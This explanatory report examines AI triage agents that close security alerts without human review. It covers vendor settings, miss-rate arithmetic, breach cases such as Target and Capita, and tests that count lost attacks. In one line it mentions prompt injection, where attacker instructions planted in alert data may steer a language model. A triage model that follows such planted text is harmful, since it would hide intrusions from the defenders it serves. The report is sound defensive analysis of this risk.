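# Closing security alerts without human review: missed intrusions, confidence thresholds and checks

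## What closing a security alert means and why it is being automated

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives, investigates and responds to an organisation's security alerts. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some recorded activity matched a rule or looked unusual, such as a sign-in from a new country or a mailbox rule that forwards messages to an outside address. Most alerts come from harmless activity, and closing an alert means ending work on it because the activity was judged harmless. Analysts have traditionally done this by hand. Software companies now sell AI systems that investigate alerts and, where the customer allows it, close those they classify as harmless without human review. Such a system is called a triage agent, and is usually a large language model connected to search tools. Closing an alert in this way is called autonomous closure.

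SOCs mostly learn of attacks through alerts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a yearly survey from the training organisation SANS Institute, asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. The most common answer was alerts from endpoint security, the software that watches laptops and servers, at 86%. Automated alerts from the central log system followed at 78%, compared with 63% for evidence from proactive hunting. A wrong closure therefore removes the notice the team would most likely have acted on. In a staged intrusion, an attack that proceeds in steps, this may be the earliest notice. Wrong closures have preceded known breaches.

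### One alert, from rule to verdict

The central log system, called the SIEM (security information and event management), stores records from computers, sign-in services and cloud accounts, lets analysts search them, and runs many of the detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff are usually divided into tiers. Tier 1 does the first sorting of alerts, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for undetected intruders and does forensic work. Triage agents mostly take over Tier 1 work.

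Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has described how its own security team handles an alert. Suppose a rule fires on an action taken in a cloud account from an unfamiliar network address. The engineers who maintain the rule have tagged it with the checks that apply, and the alert starts a scripted workflow that runs up to 16 database queries. One query looks for a low-risk sign-in through Okta, which manages staff log-ins, from the same address within the past 24 hours. If any query returns a result, the workflow closes the alert and labels it with the reason. The Okta query checks whether the address is familiar but does not examine the action that set off the rule.

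If every query comes back empty, the workflow gathers context from more than 20 data sources. This context includes the user's role and recent sign-in locations, other alerts on the same user, machine or address in the past 72 hours, and the outcomes of similar cases. A first agent uses it to assess the alert in a fixed format: true or false positive; malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign; high or low confidence. If the agent labels the alert a false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes it, typically within a minute of its creation.

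Any other answer opens a case, a shared file for the evidence. Specialised agents for macOS, Windows, Amazon's cloud and other systems add factual findings to it, but are instructed not to give a verdict. A final agent then writes a report and a verdict, using only the case and Elastic's library of threat research. If this verdict is again a high-confidence false positive, the workflow closes both the case and the alert. Otherwise, a human analyst takes over the case with the evidence already assembled. By then the alert has passed three points at which it could have ended without anyone looking at it, the first of which involved no AI.

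### What "false positive" covers, and how far a closure reaches

The term "false positive" is used for two kinds of alert, and the difference between them matters for closure. In a false alarm proper, the rule matched something it was not meant to catch, such as an innocent file with the same name as an attack tool. In a correct match on legitimate activity, the event took place, but the person responsible was entitled to do it. In an attack, the event took place and was hostile. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* labels these three cases "False Positive", "Benign (True Positive)" and "True Positive", and adds "Inconclusive". Many products do not distinguish all three. Elastic's *Triage alerts* gives a travelling user as its example of a false positive, which is a correct match on legitimate activity.

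The two kinds of harmless alert need different evidence. Logs alone can often show that a rule misfired. To close the traveller's alert, someone has to know that the employee was abroad, because an intruder with a stolen password can leave much the same record.

Closures also differ in how much they affect. Closing one alert changes the status of a single record, which leaves the queue but stays searchable. Closing a case ends an investigation, including any other alerts that analysts have linked to it. A rule exception or suppression rule keeps similar future alerts from reaching anyone. For the travelling user, Elastic's guide recommends closing the alert and then adding an exception to the rule. Panther's *Alert Triage and Automation* advertises an agent that traces a false positive back to the detection rule and proposes a change to its code. Unlike the mistaken closure of one alert,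 a mistaken exception repeats the error every time the activity recurs, and it may leave no closed alert for an auditor to sample.

In an intermediate form, analysts using Microsoft's triage agent can correct its verdicts on reported emails and save the correction as a "lesson", which the agent then applies to similar emails. This doesn't remove any alerts, but one person's judgement now affects how the agent classifies many later ones.

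### Counting the errors

Few security alerts come from real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The table below uses that proportion, but its other counts are invented for illustration.

| | Closed as harmless | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from attacks | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 89,998 | 9,992 | 99,990 |
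| All alerts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that the system closed as harmless, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Closure accuracy is the share of closed alerts that were harmless. For the same system and the same alerts, it is 89,998 in 90,000, or 99.998%.

Closure accuracy alone is nearly useless at such a base rate. A system that closed all 100,000 alerts unread would have 99.99% closure accuracy and a 100% miss rate. CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy for its triage agent, measured against its own analysts' decisions. A buyer cannot work out a miss rate from that figure either without knowing how many attacks were in the test and how the agent handled them.

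The miss rate also has a limit, because it counts alerts and one intrusion may raise several. If the two closed alerts came from an attack whose other alerts reached an analyst, the SOC could still have caught the attack. If the attack raised no other alerts, it is a lost case, meaning an attack that was detected but had all its alerts closed.

The escalated column shows why there is pressure to close more alerts. In this example, analysts receive 10,000 alerts, 8 of which matter, or one in 1,250. Ndichu and colleagues explain this difficulty by citing Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare enough, most alerts are false alarms even if the classifier is very accurate.

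### Rules, playbooks, classifiers and agents

Four kinds of automation can end an alert's handling, and a large SOC may run all of them.

- A fixed suppression rule hides or resolves every alert that meets a written condition, such as one from an approved scanning machine.
- A scripted playbook runs a set series of look-ups and acts on the results. Elastic's Okta query belongs here. Tools for this purpose go by the name SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response).
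- A trained classifier learns from past alerts with known outcomes. In the formal description by Ndichu and colleagues it is a function from a list of numerical features to one of two outputs, pass or suppress. It scores the features it receives and does not go looking for more evidence.
- A triage agent searches for evidence, chooses at least some of its next steps in the light of what it has found, and returns a verdict with written reasons.

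An agent can handle alerts that nobody wrote a script for, an advantage over static rules that Microsoft cites when describing the earlier, phishing-only version of its agent. Elastic's team still prefers a query wherever one will do, because queries need few resources, are repeatable, and can be read by an engineer to see why they went wrong. A language model may invent facts, reason differently from one run to the next, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the data (prompt injection).

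Microsoft's agent skips any alert that a tuning rule has already resolved, so customers who want the agent to examine those alerts have to disable the rules. An audit of only the agent's verdicts would exclude every alert that the tuning rules had resolved.

### How makers sell closure authority in 2026

Vendors' own pages are good evidence of what a customer can switch on but very weak evidence of how well it works. Elastic Security 9.5 offers a packaged workflow for alert analysis. According to Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, the customer chooses the detection rules it applies to, the agent, the language model (which may run on the customer's own machines) and the confidence required for closure. According to the settings documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*, the workflow gives the model related alerts, the rule's history and information on how similar alerts were closed. The model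 returns a verdict of true positive, false positive or inconclusive, with a confidence score and a rationale. The workflow closes the alert if the verdict is false positive and the score is within the configured range, which is 0.85 to 1 by default. Elastic does not present the score as a measured rate of correct verdicts, and a SOC needs to base a defensible closure threshold on its own data and on the harm a missed intrusion would do.

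Elastic gives conflicting accounts of whether automatic closure is on by default. The settings documentation lists it as on, but the product announcement describes it as disabled until the customer turns it on. An operator who relied on the announcement could attach the workflow to a rule just to get notes, and have alerts closed as well. The only safe course is to check the setting in the installed version.

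In the announcement, Elastic suggests starting by only adding notes and tags to alerts from a few well-understood rules, comparing the output with what analysts would have done, and then enabling closure one rule at a time. It also recommends monitoring missed attacks more closely than reductions in queue length.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of its Defender product, works on the types of alert that the customer selects during setup. The customer also gives the agent its own identity and grants it permissions, including the right to manage alerts. When the agent classifies an alert as a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it, but it leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious. The agent's established use is checking emails that staff report as suspicious. Its handling of cloud and identity alerts is in preview.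 These include alerts about possible web shells (hidden pages through which an intruder controls a server), possible credential-theft tools, and accounts compromised after a password-spray attack, in which someone tries common passwords on many accounts. If real, such alerts mean that an intruder may already be inside the customer's systems.

Other makers set different limits on automatic closure. Panther lets customers set separate confidence thresholds by severity and by type of detection. CrowdStrike's agent supplies a verdict and a confidence score, and the customer's playbooks determine whether the alert closes. Splunk states that its triage agent only makes recommendations and never changes an alert's fields. Whether a triage agent can close alerts therefore depends on the product and configuration a SOC chooses. Many SOCs have not yet settled how they use AI. In Crowley's 2026 survey,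 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

### The case for automation

One argument for automation is that alerts arrive faster than analysts can review them. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, describes a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, the full working day of about 94 analysts. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, puts a typical SOC at ten full-time staff, and 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Ten people on forty-hour weeks supply about 57 hours of work a day, enough for some 340 ten-minute alerts if they did nothing else. Organisations in a 2025 survey by Prophet Security, which sells triage agents, averaged 960 alerts a day, and large enterprises averaged 3,181,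 according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs*.

Many alerts therefore go unopened, though nobody has a trustworthy figure for how many. The SANS paper states that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It credits both figures to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's published report of that survey contains neither. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives a mean of 28% uninvestigated and a median of 22%, down from nearly 40% in the company's previous survey. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute study, commissioned by another vendor, Crogl, in which more than half of alerts went uninvestigated. Vendors are behind all of these estimates. The unopened share is large in each, but together they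 support only a broad range, from about a fifth to over a half.

Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of the 250 professionals in Prophet's latest survey knew of an uninvestigated alert that later became a material incident. The figure is self-reported, but respondents have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own failures.

Speed is another reason to automate. The SANS paper cites a CrowdStrike average of 48 minutes for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. That figure is older, and Elastic's security team writes that AI assistance has since cut the time from first access to data theft from days to hours. In Prophet's survey, an alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took about 75 minutes more. The medians were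 lower, at 23 and roughly 45 minutes, but even their sum exceeds the 48-minute breakout time. Elastic claims to have cut its own triage from 30 minutes to under 3.

The need for speed is a reason to have an agent investigate and escalate alerts, which it can do without the power to close them. Letting it close alerts helps indirectly, because if the same ten people still have to review everything it investigates, urgent cases wait behind harmless ones and much of the time saved is lost.

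An agent should be compared with SOCs as they are, since an alert that nobody opens is dismissed just as silently as one that an agent closes. Of the ten attack alerts in the table, a SOC that left 28% of its alerts unopened at random would miss about three, even if its analysts made no mistakes, while the imaginary agent misses two. But SOCs open the severe alerts first. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), drawing on a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts, and nearly 2% on endpoints. The article treats this as alarming, but its estimate of 54 missed threats a year does not follow from its figures. It takes 1% of 450,000 yearly alerts, which would be 4,500, and the 1% was a share of incidents, not alerts. The same finding means that about 99% of confirmed incidents began with an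 alert already marked as more serious. A SOC that works through alerts by severity therefore probably misses far fewer attacks than its unopened share suggests, and an agent with a 20% miss rate on the serious alerts could do worse than the overstretched team it relieves.

Neglected alerts can also be counted. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision, and a manager who sees this rate rise can ask for more staff. Once an agent gives a verdict on every alert, the backlog disappears from the figures whether or not the verdicts are right.

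## How early signs of an intrusion come to be dismissed

Most wrong closures look reasonable at the time. A staged intrusion tends to raise the same alerts that employees raise when they travel, replace a phone or repair a server, and the innocent explanation for any one of those alerts is usually true. If 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, an analyst who handles 40 alerts a day will see one of these about once a year, assuming 250 working days. Closing every alert is the right decision on almost all the other days, so the analyst gets very little practice at recognising a real attack.

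### An invented intrusion in five alerts

Suppose an intruder buys an accounts manager's password and tricks her into approving one sign-in prompt. Over the next week he enters her account, registers his own phone to approve later sign-ins, starts a remote administration tool on a file server, scans the internal network and copies 60 gigabytes of files to an outside storage service. Each step raises one alert. The example and the times in the table are fictional.

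| Alert | Hours after the sign-in | Innocent explanation that fits | Warning time lost by closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from a new country | 0 | The manager is travelling | 6 hours |
| New phone registered to approve sign-ins | 6 | She has replaced her phone | 44 hours |
| Remote administration tool started on a file server | 50 | IT staff are repairing the server | 48 hours |
| One computer contacting hundreds of internal addresses | 98 | An inventory tool or approved scanner is running | 72 hours |
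| 60 gigabytes sent to outside storage | 170 | A department is moving or backing up its files | None left: the theft has begun |

The last column gives the time until the next alert, which is the delay if the SOC wrongly closes one alert but escalates the next. Closing the sign-in alert delays the response by only six hours if an analyst takes up the phone alert that afternoon. Closing the first four alerts delays it by 170 hours, just over a week, and the SOC then learns of the intrusion while the intruder is taking the files.

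Each closed alert also adds to the work of removing the intruder. Just after the sign-in, the SOC can reset the manager's password and end her open sessions. Six hours later, it must also find and remove the intruder's phone from her account, because he may be able to use it to reset the password again. Once he controls the file server, he may have collected other people's passwords from it, and changing the manager's password no longer shuts him out. An analyst who escalates only the scan alert still has three days before the theft, but must search many accounts and machines in that time.

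Closing one alert can make it seem more reasonable to close the next. Suppose an analyst closes the sign-in alert with the note "user travelling" without checking that there was a trip. When an alert about a new phone follows six hours later, the phone looks like a replacement for one lost on the trip. A triage agent that takes past closures into account, as Elastic's does, can make the same mistake by using a wrong, unchecked label on the sign-in as evidence for closing the phone alert.

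The later alerts may not mention the manager. The tool alert identifies a server, and the scan alert identifies a network address. Five analysts could each close one of the five alerts for a sensible reason, and none of them would see that the activity is harmless only if all five innocent explanations are true in the same week. Combining weak alerts across accounts and machines is a separate task from judging each one.

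Intruders also try to make their activity look innocent. Thieves who stole payment card data from the US retailer Target in 2013 disguised some of their software as a legitimate IT management product. They sent the stolen data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among normal activity during the shops' busiest hours. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press articles and expert analyses, describes both tactics. Other intruders use tools already on the victim's machines, which is known as living off the land. An alert about such a tool often identifies the program correctly but doesn't show whether an intruder or a legitimate user ran it.

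### Three failures that look alike afterwards

When people say a company missed or ignored an alert, they may be describing any of three failures. Staff may have examined the alert and wrongly closed it as harmless, they may never have opened it, or they may have recognised a possible attack but responded too late or too narrowly.

The remedy depends on how the failure happened. Stricter requirements for closing an alert would prevent some wrong closures, but would not help with alerts that nobody opened. A triage agent can open every alert, so it is a plausible remedy for neglect, but it could also wrongly close any of them. If staff recognise an attack but cannot isolate the affected machine, more accurate verdicts will not help.

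Public accounts of four breaches are detailed enough to attempt this sorting. Only those of the Target breach come close to documenting that an alert was wrongly closed.

### Target, 2013: evaluated and set aside

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, Target's chief financial officer said the company logged more than a billion technical activities on an average day (Mulligan, 2014). Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations center, whose staff reviewed them and opened dozens of cases a day. Intruders entered the network on 12 November 2013 with credentials belonging to a heating and ventilation contractor. The software passed some of their activity on to the center, where security professionals evaluated it.

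Mulligan did not say what activity they evaluated. The Senate Commerce Committee staff, relying on a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation, describe alerts from FireEye, a malware detection product. FireEye raised an urgent alert on 30 November, when the intruders installed software for moving stolen data out of the network, and another around midnight between 2 and 3 December, when they installed an update. Symantec's antivirus product had flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

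Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that the SOC team had interpreted the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up". Nobody at Target explained that judgement in the testimony or the statement. The FireEye alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggest that analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the product raised such alerts often. This is conjecture, but it describes a familiar problem. An alert's name gives a busy analyst no reason to single it out if the same name fits hundreds of harmless files.

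Deciding that activity "did not warrant immediate follow up" is also a weaker judgment than deciding it was harmless. The team may have meant to return to the alert, and the spokeswoman said in the same statement that Target had "acted upon" the activity, but the Senate staff write that the security team did not react to the FireEye alarms. The Target case is therefore good evidence that people looked at signs of the intrusion and misjudged their importance, but weaker evidence that they closed a particular FireEye alert as a false positive.

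Target learned of the theft on 12 December, twelve days after the first reported FireEye alert, when the Justice Department told it of suspicious activity on payment cards used in its stores. The SOC had only about two days from that alert to keep the stolen data inside the network. Malware on the tills was already collecting card numbers by the end of November, and the data began to leave for an outside server on 2 December, according to a security company that the Senate staff cite. The breach eventually affected about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers.

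Human review did not protect Target here. FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to, so stopping the malware depended on people responding to the alerts. If the press account is right, FireEye detected the malware correctly and people then misjudged the alerts.

### A US agency, 2024: an alert nobody saw

*CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*, a 2025 advisory from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a clearer case of neglect. On 11 July 2024, intruders broke into a public-facing server at a large, unnamed federal civilian agency. The server ran the mapping software GeoServer, and the intruders got in through a flaw that had become public eleven days earlier.

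On 15 July the agency's endpoint software detected Stowaway on that server and raised an alert. Stowaway is a publicly available tool that relays traffic, and the intruders used it to reach internal systems from outside. Nobody at the agency saw the alert. CISA says this was because the agency did not review endpoint alerts continuously. On 24 July the intruders broke into a second GeoServer through the same flaw, and by the end of the month they had also reached a web server and a database server.

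The SOC discovered the intruders on 31 July, sixteen days after the unseen alert, when the endpoint software flagged a suspicious file on the database server. More alerts followed as the intruders tried several of Windows' own tools to transfer the file. This time the SOC isolated the server, started an investigation and asked CISA for help, and the intrusion was traced back to the first GeoServer. The agency's analysts could evidently follow up an alert once they looked at it.

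No one assessed the 15 July alert, so this case gives the strongest support to automated triage. An agent working at all hours would have opened the alert, and the detection of a known relay tool on a public-facing server would have given it a good starting point, but it might not have escalated the alert. The agent also could not have helped with the web server, which had no endpoint protection and so could not raise an endpoint alert.

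### Medibank, 2022: an ambiguous record

The record of the breach at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, is consistent with an alert being either wrongly closed or never opened. The details are allegations from the Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), which the privacy regulator filed to open a civil case against the company. No court had tested them at that point.

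By this account, a contractor's employee had saved his Medibank passwords in a personal browser profile, and malware on his home computer stole them. On about 23 August 2022 an intruder used them to enter Medibank's network through its remote-access service, which did not require a second proof of identity. Over the next two days the endpoint software raised alerts about the intruder's activity and sent them to an email address used by the IT security operations team. Neither Medibank nor its service provider "appropriately triaged or escalated" them. The software raised further alerts over the following weeks, while the intruder copied about 520 gigabytes of data, but neither company triaged or escalated those appropriately either.

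The regulator's phrase could mean that nobody read the email, or that somebody read it and dismissed it. If nobody read the mailbox, Medibank needed people or software to watch it. If a contractor read the alerts and thought the activity was legitimate administration, the company needed a better test for closing them. That explanation would have been easy to believe, because the stolen credentials included an administrator account with access to most of Medibank's systems.

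On 11 October, 48 days after the earliest alerts, the security team did act on one. It concerned changes to files needed to exploit ProxyNotShell, a known weakness in Microsoft's mail server, and the team treated it as a high-severity incident. Medibank called in an outside forensic firm the same day, but did not know that customer data had left its network until at least 16 October, when one of the firm's analysts noticed suspicious volumes of outgoing traffic. An analyst who saw the 11 October alert only as a mail server problem could have fixed the server and closed the alert.

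### Capita, 2023: 58 hours to isolate one laptop

Attackers breached Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include pension administration, in March 2023. The fullest account is in the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Capita admitted the infringements and agreed to pay £14 million.

An employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious script. At 08:00 on 22 March the endpoint software raised an alert rated P2, the second-highest of Capita's four priorities. The alert gave the device's network address, contained the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", and came with a written procedure for the analyst. About fifty minutes later the SOC received an automatic notice that it was missing its response target. At 12:21 the intruder logged in with a domain administrator account, one of the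 most powerful kinds of account on a company network. The SOC isolated the laptop at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert.

Capita has given two accounts of those 58 hours. In 2024 it told the ICO that the endpoint software had detected a suspect process, which Capita did not at first connect with Qakbot, a known type of malware. It escalated the alert on 24 March because the software had detected the theft of stored passwords. In 2025 it said that the software had stopped the process at once, and that the SOC could not immediately remove the laptop from the network and had raised a ticket to do so. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier replies had not mentioned that the software automatically stopped the process, and that the incident log did not clearly confirm it.

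If the 2025 account is right, Capita recognised the danger but failed to act on it in time. The 2024 account is closer to describing an alert that waited in a queue, perhaps after someone underestimated it. In neither account was the alert wrongly closed, since it stayed open throughout.

The SOC had one analyst per shift. Its target was to answer 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, but it had answered less than 30% in that time in every month since November 2022. Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. There were indeed twice as many P2 alerts in March as the recent average, which made the work harder, but the ICO was not persuaded because the SOC had done slightly worse in December and January, when there were far fewer alerts.

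The regulator concluded that a response within one hour, or four at most, would probably have confined the attack to a single device. The intruder obtained the administrator account after four hours and 21 minutes, so most of the 58-hour delay came after the best chance of containment had passed. When the SOC did act, its response was too narrow for the stage the attack had reached. It isolated the laptop, had antivirus software run on it and changed the user's password. Capita released the laptop from quarantine on 28 March after a clean scan. The intruder still had the administrator account, and on 29 March began copying out data relating to about 6.7 million people.

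The ICO could not establish whether anyone had checked the rest of the network after isolating the laptop, although the written procedure included finding out how far the attack had spread. The clean scan covered only one machine. Correctly handling an alert on one machine can therefore have much the same effect as wrongly closing it if the intruder has already moved to another.

A triage agent might have read the alert within a minute and recommended isolating the laptop, but a person had to do it. The agent would have escalated the alert to the same lone analyst, whose queue was already overdue, so its recommendation alone would have made little difference. The agent would have helped if it had freed up the analyst by closing harmless alerts, or if Capita had also let it isolate machines.

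### What breach reports cannot show

Breach investigators work backwards from the harm. Once they know which server the thieves used, an alert on that server looks important, and the decision to set it aside looks careless. Nobody investigates or writes about decisions to set aside alerts that really were harmless.

The figures Mulligan gave the Senate give a rough sense of how large this unseen group can be. If "a few hundred" events a day means 300 and "dozens" of cases means 40, Target's SOC set aside about 260 events a day without opening a case, or 7,800 in the thirty days between the intruders' arrival and the Justice Department's call. If ten of those came from the intruders, the SOC was right about 99.87% of them. Target still suffered one of the largest retail breaches of its time, and the rate would be just as high in a company that suffered no harm. The four breaches can show how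 alerts come to be dismissed, but not how often dismissed alerts turn out to be attacks.

Published cases are also a poor sample of these failures. Some intruders are never found, and the alerts they triggered remain labelled harmless. Others are caught by a later alert before they do any damage, and the company may never check who closed the earlier alerts. A company that discovers a mistaken closure on its own has little reason to announce it. The four cases here became public because a regulator investigated, a Senate committee called a witness, or a government agency helped with the response and chose to publish.

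A decisive alert closed by an AI system would be even harder to recognise from outside. An overdue notice, a status change 58 hours after the alert and months of missed targets made Capita's failure visible. If a triage agent had wrongly closed the same alert at 08:01, Capita would have counted it as answered within the hour, and its response figures would have improved. An investigator would have had to search thousands of closed alerts to find it, provided Capita had kept them.

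Even a public report might not reveal that an AI agent dismissed the alerts. The Australian Information Commissioner said of Medibank that nobody appropriately triaged or escalated the alerts, which could equally describe an AI system's wrong verdict or an unread mailbox. The number of published AI failures is therefore a poor guide to how often triage agents dismiss real attacks. A better estimate has to come from tests whose organisers know beforehand which alerts belong to an attack.

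## Testing which attacks a system dismisses

A tester can directly measure how many attacks a triage agent dismisses by giving it alerts from known attacks and counting the ones it closes. Stellar Cyber, Elastic and CrowdStrike instead advertise accuracy figures, which may refer to closure accuracy, agreement with analysts, or the share of all verdicts that were correct. A system can do well on any of these while closing a large fraction of the attack alerts it receives.

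Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts and 100 of them come from attacks, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The table compares three imaginary systems on these alerts.

| System | Attack alerts closed (of 100) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 99,900) | Closure accuracy | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 100 | 0 | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| Misses 40% of attack alerts | 40 | 9,990 | 99.96% | 89.97% |
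| Misses 5% of attack alerts | 5 | 19,980 | 99.99% | 80.02% |

The system that misses 40% of attack alerts still has a closure accuracy of about 99.96%. Closure accuracy ranks the three systems correctly, but a system that closes everything scores only 0.1 percentage points below a perfect one. The share of correct verdicts ranks them in reverse order because it counts a needless escalation and a missed attack as one error each, and a cautious system makes many needless escalations.

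The share of closures that are wrong is roughly the base rate times the miss rate, divided by the share of harmless alerts that the system closes. With a base rate of 0.1%, a miss rate of 40% and 90% of harmless alerts closed, this gives 0.001 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about one wrong closure in 2,250. At a company with half as many attacks, the same system would make about one wrong closure in 4,500, though it would be no better at recognising an attack.

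### What the makers' figures leave open

In 2026 Stellar Cyber announced that its triage product had reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts over 124 days of customer trials (Help Net Security, *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*). The company based this figure on reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials. It measures agreement with analysts, not the share of attacks the product missed.

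Disagreement on 0.3% of 138,475 alerts comes to about 415 alerts. The product escalated 15% of all alerts as true positives, so it clearly recognised many that customers wanted to see. Many of those may have been phishing emails, since the announcement mentions models trained on phishing patterns. Serious intrusions are much rarer, so the 415 disagreements could include every one that occurred during the trials. The announcement does not break the disagreements down, so they could also all be harmless alerts that the product escalated and the analysts would have closed.

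Even the figure of 415 is uncertain. ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, a summary on a news aggregator, gives 8,047 closed tickets as 64% of the product's decisions. That implies about 12,600 decisions in total, perhaps because one ticket can hold several alerts. If the 99.7% refers to those decisions, there were only about 38 disagreements, though each may cover many alerts. An aggregator is weak evidence, but a buyer should ask whether the maker counted alerts or tickets.

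Measuring agreement also assumes that the analysts' verdicts are correct. If an agent and an analyst both dismiss the first alert of an intrusion, the trial counts it as a success. CrowdStrike's figure of more than 98% agreement has the same weakness. If 1 in 1,000 alerts comes from an attack, that figure allows up to twenty disagreements for every attack alert.

Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from the agents in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% after the team gave them more context, without changing the language model. The added context included the written investigation guide for each detection rule, details of the user's job, and analysts' reasons for closing cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. The 92% figure also comes from the product's maker, and it doesn't show whether the miss rate fell, stayed the same or rose. Wrong verdicts fell from 400 to 80 in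 every 1,000, but if ten of those 1,000 cases were attacks, the agents could have missed all ten and still reached 92%. The mistakes that Elastic describes are harmless activity that the agents called suspicious, so much of the gain may be fewer false alarms.

Past closures can improve this figure without helping the agents find attacks. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that closed every alert from that rule would be correct 96% of the time but would miss both true positives.

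The measurement also depends on what analysts do after seeing the agent's verdict. Elastic compares the verdict with the closure reason the analyst selects. Its analysts have a button, "Close Case: AI Correct", that fills in the notes and closes the case. If an analyst clicks it without checking, the verdict is still counted as correct. The agents are instructed to treat that closure reason as the truth when similar cases arrive.

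Research papers can have the same gap. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, tested a group of cooperating agents on alerts from working SOCs. They list recall, the share of alerts needing action that the system caught, among their measures, but their results table instead gives an F1 score of 0.78 for those alerts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of escalated alerts that deserved escalation, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A score of 0.78 could come from a system that misses nothing but escalates many harmless alerts, or from one that misses 36% of the alerts needing action and escalates nothing harmless.

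The same table gives a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%. This would usually mean the share of harmless alerts that the system escalated, but Wei and colleagues define it as a share of the alerts that the system judged to need no action. Read literally, their definition implies that 14.2% of the closures were wrong, which would be far more serious.

### A test that counted lost attacks

A simulation avoids the problem of unreliable labels, because its author knows which events belong to an attack. Canale (2026) built one for the preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, dated November. The simulated company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure, has 200 employees, 343 managed devices and 35 kinds of log. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

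Detection tools in the simulation raise signals, and another program combines signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. A language model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as the person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives its confidence. A "benign" label with confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

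The main test covers a day and a half, after a 12-hour warm-up in which the detection tools learned what was normal. During the test, 73 attacks began. The detection tools raised alerts for 39 of them, so the other 34 never reached the model. Of the 114 scored alerts, 59 gave the model at least one event from a scored attack.

Canale ran two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, on these alerts in several set-ups. Without triage, analysts would have received 32.7 false alarms a day.

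| Set-up | False alarms left per day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite, allowed to close only low-risk alerts at high confidence | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

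When the two models judged every alert without further limits, they removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 attack alerts, a miss rate of 36% to 53%. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks became lost cases. The agent with search tools has a smaller total because it made fewer calls to the model.

Every event the models cited in their answers was present in the alert. When Canale repeated the triage run, the verdicts were identical on all 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up. Showing that an agent cites real events and gives the same answer twice is therefore poor evidence that it catches attacks.

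### Why closed alerts and lost cases need separate counts

With a bypass that sent severe signals straight to analysts, Gemini 4 closed 22 attack alerts, one more than without it, but three fewer attacks were lost. The limits on flash-lite saved 14 of the 31 attack alerts it had closed (45%), but only 6 of the 17 lost attacks (35%). Someone comparing set-ups by miss rate alone would reject the bypass and overrate the limits.

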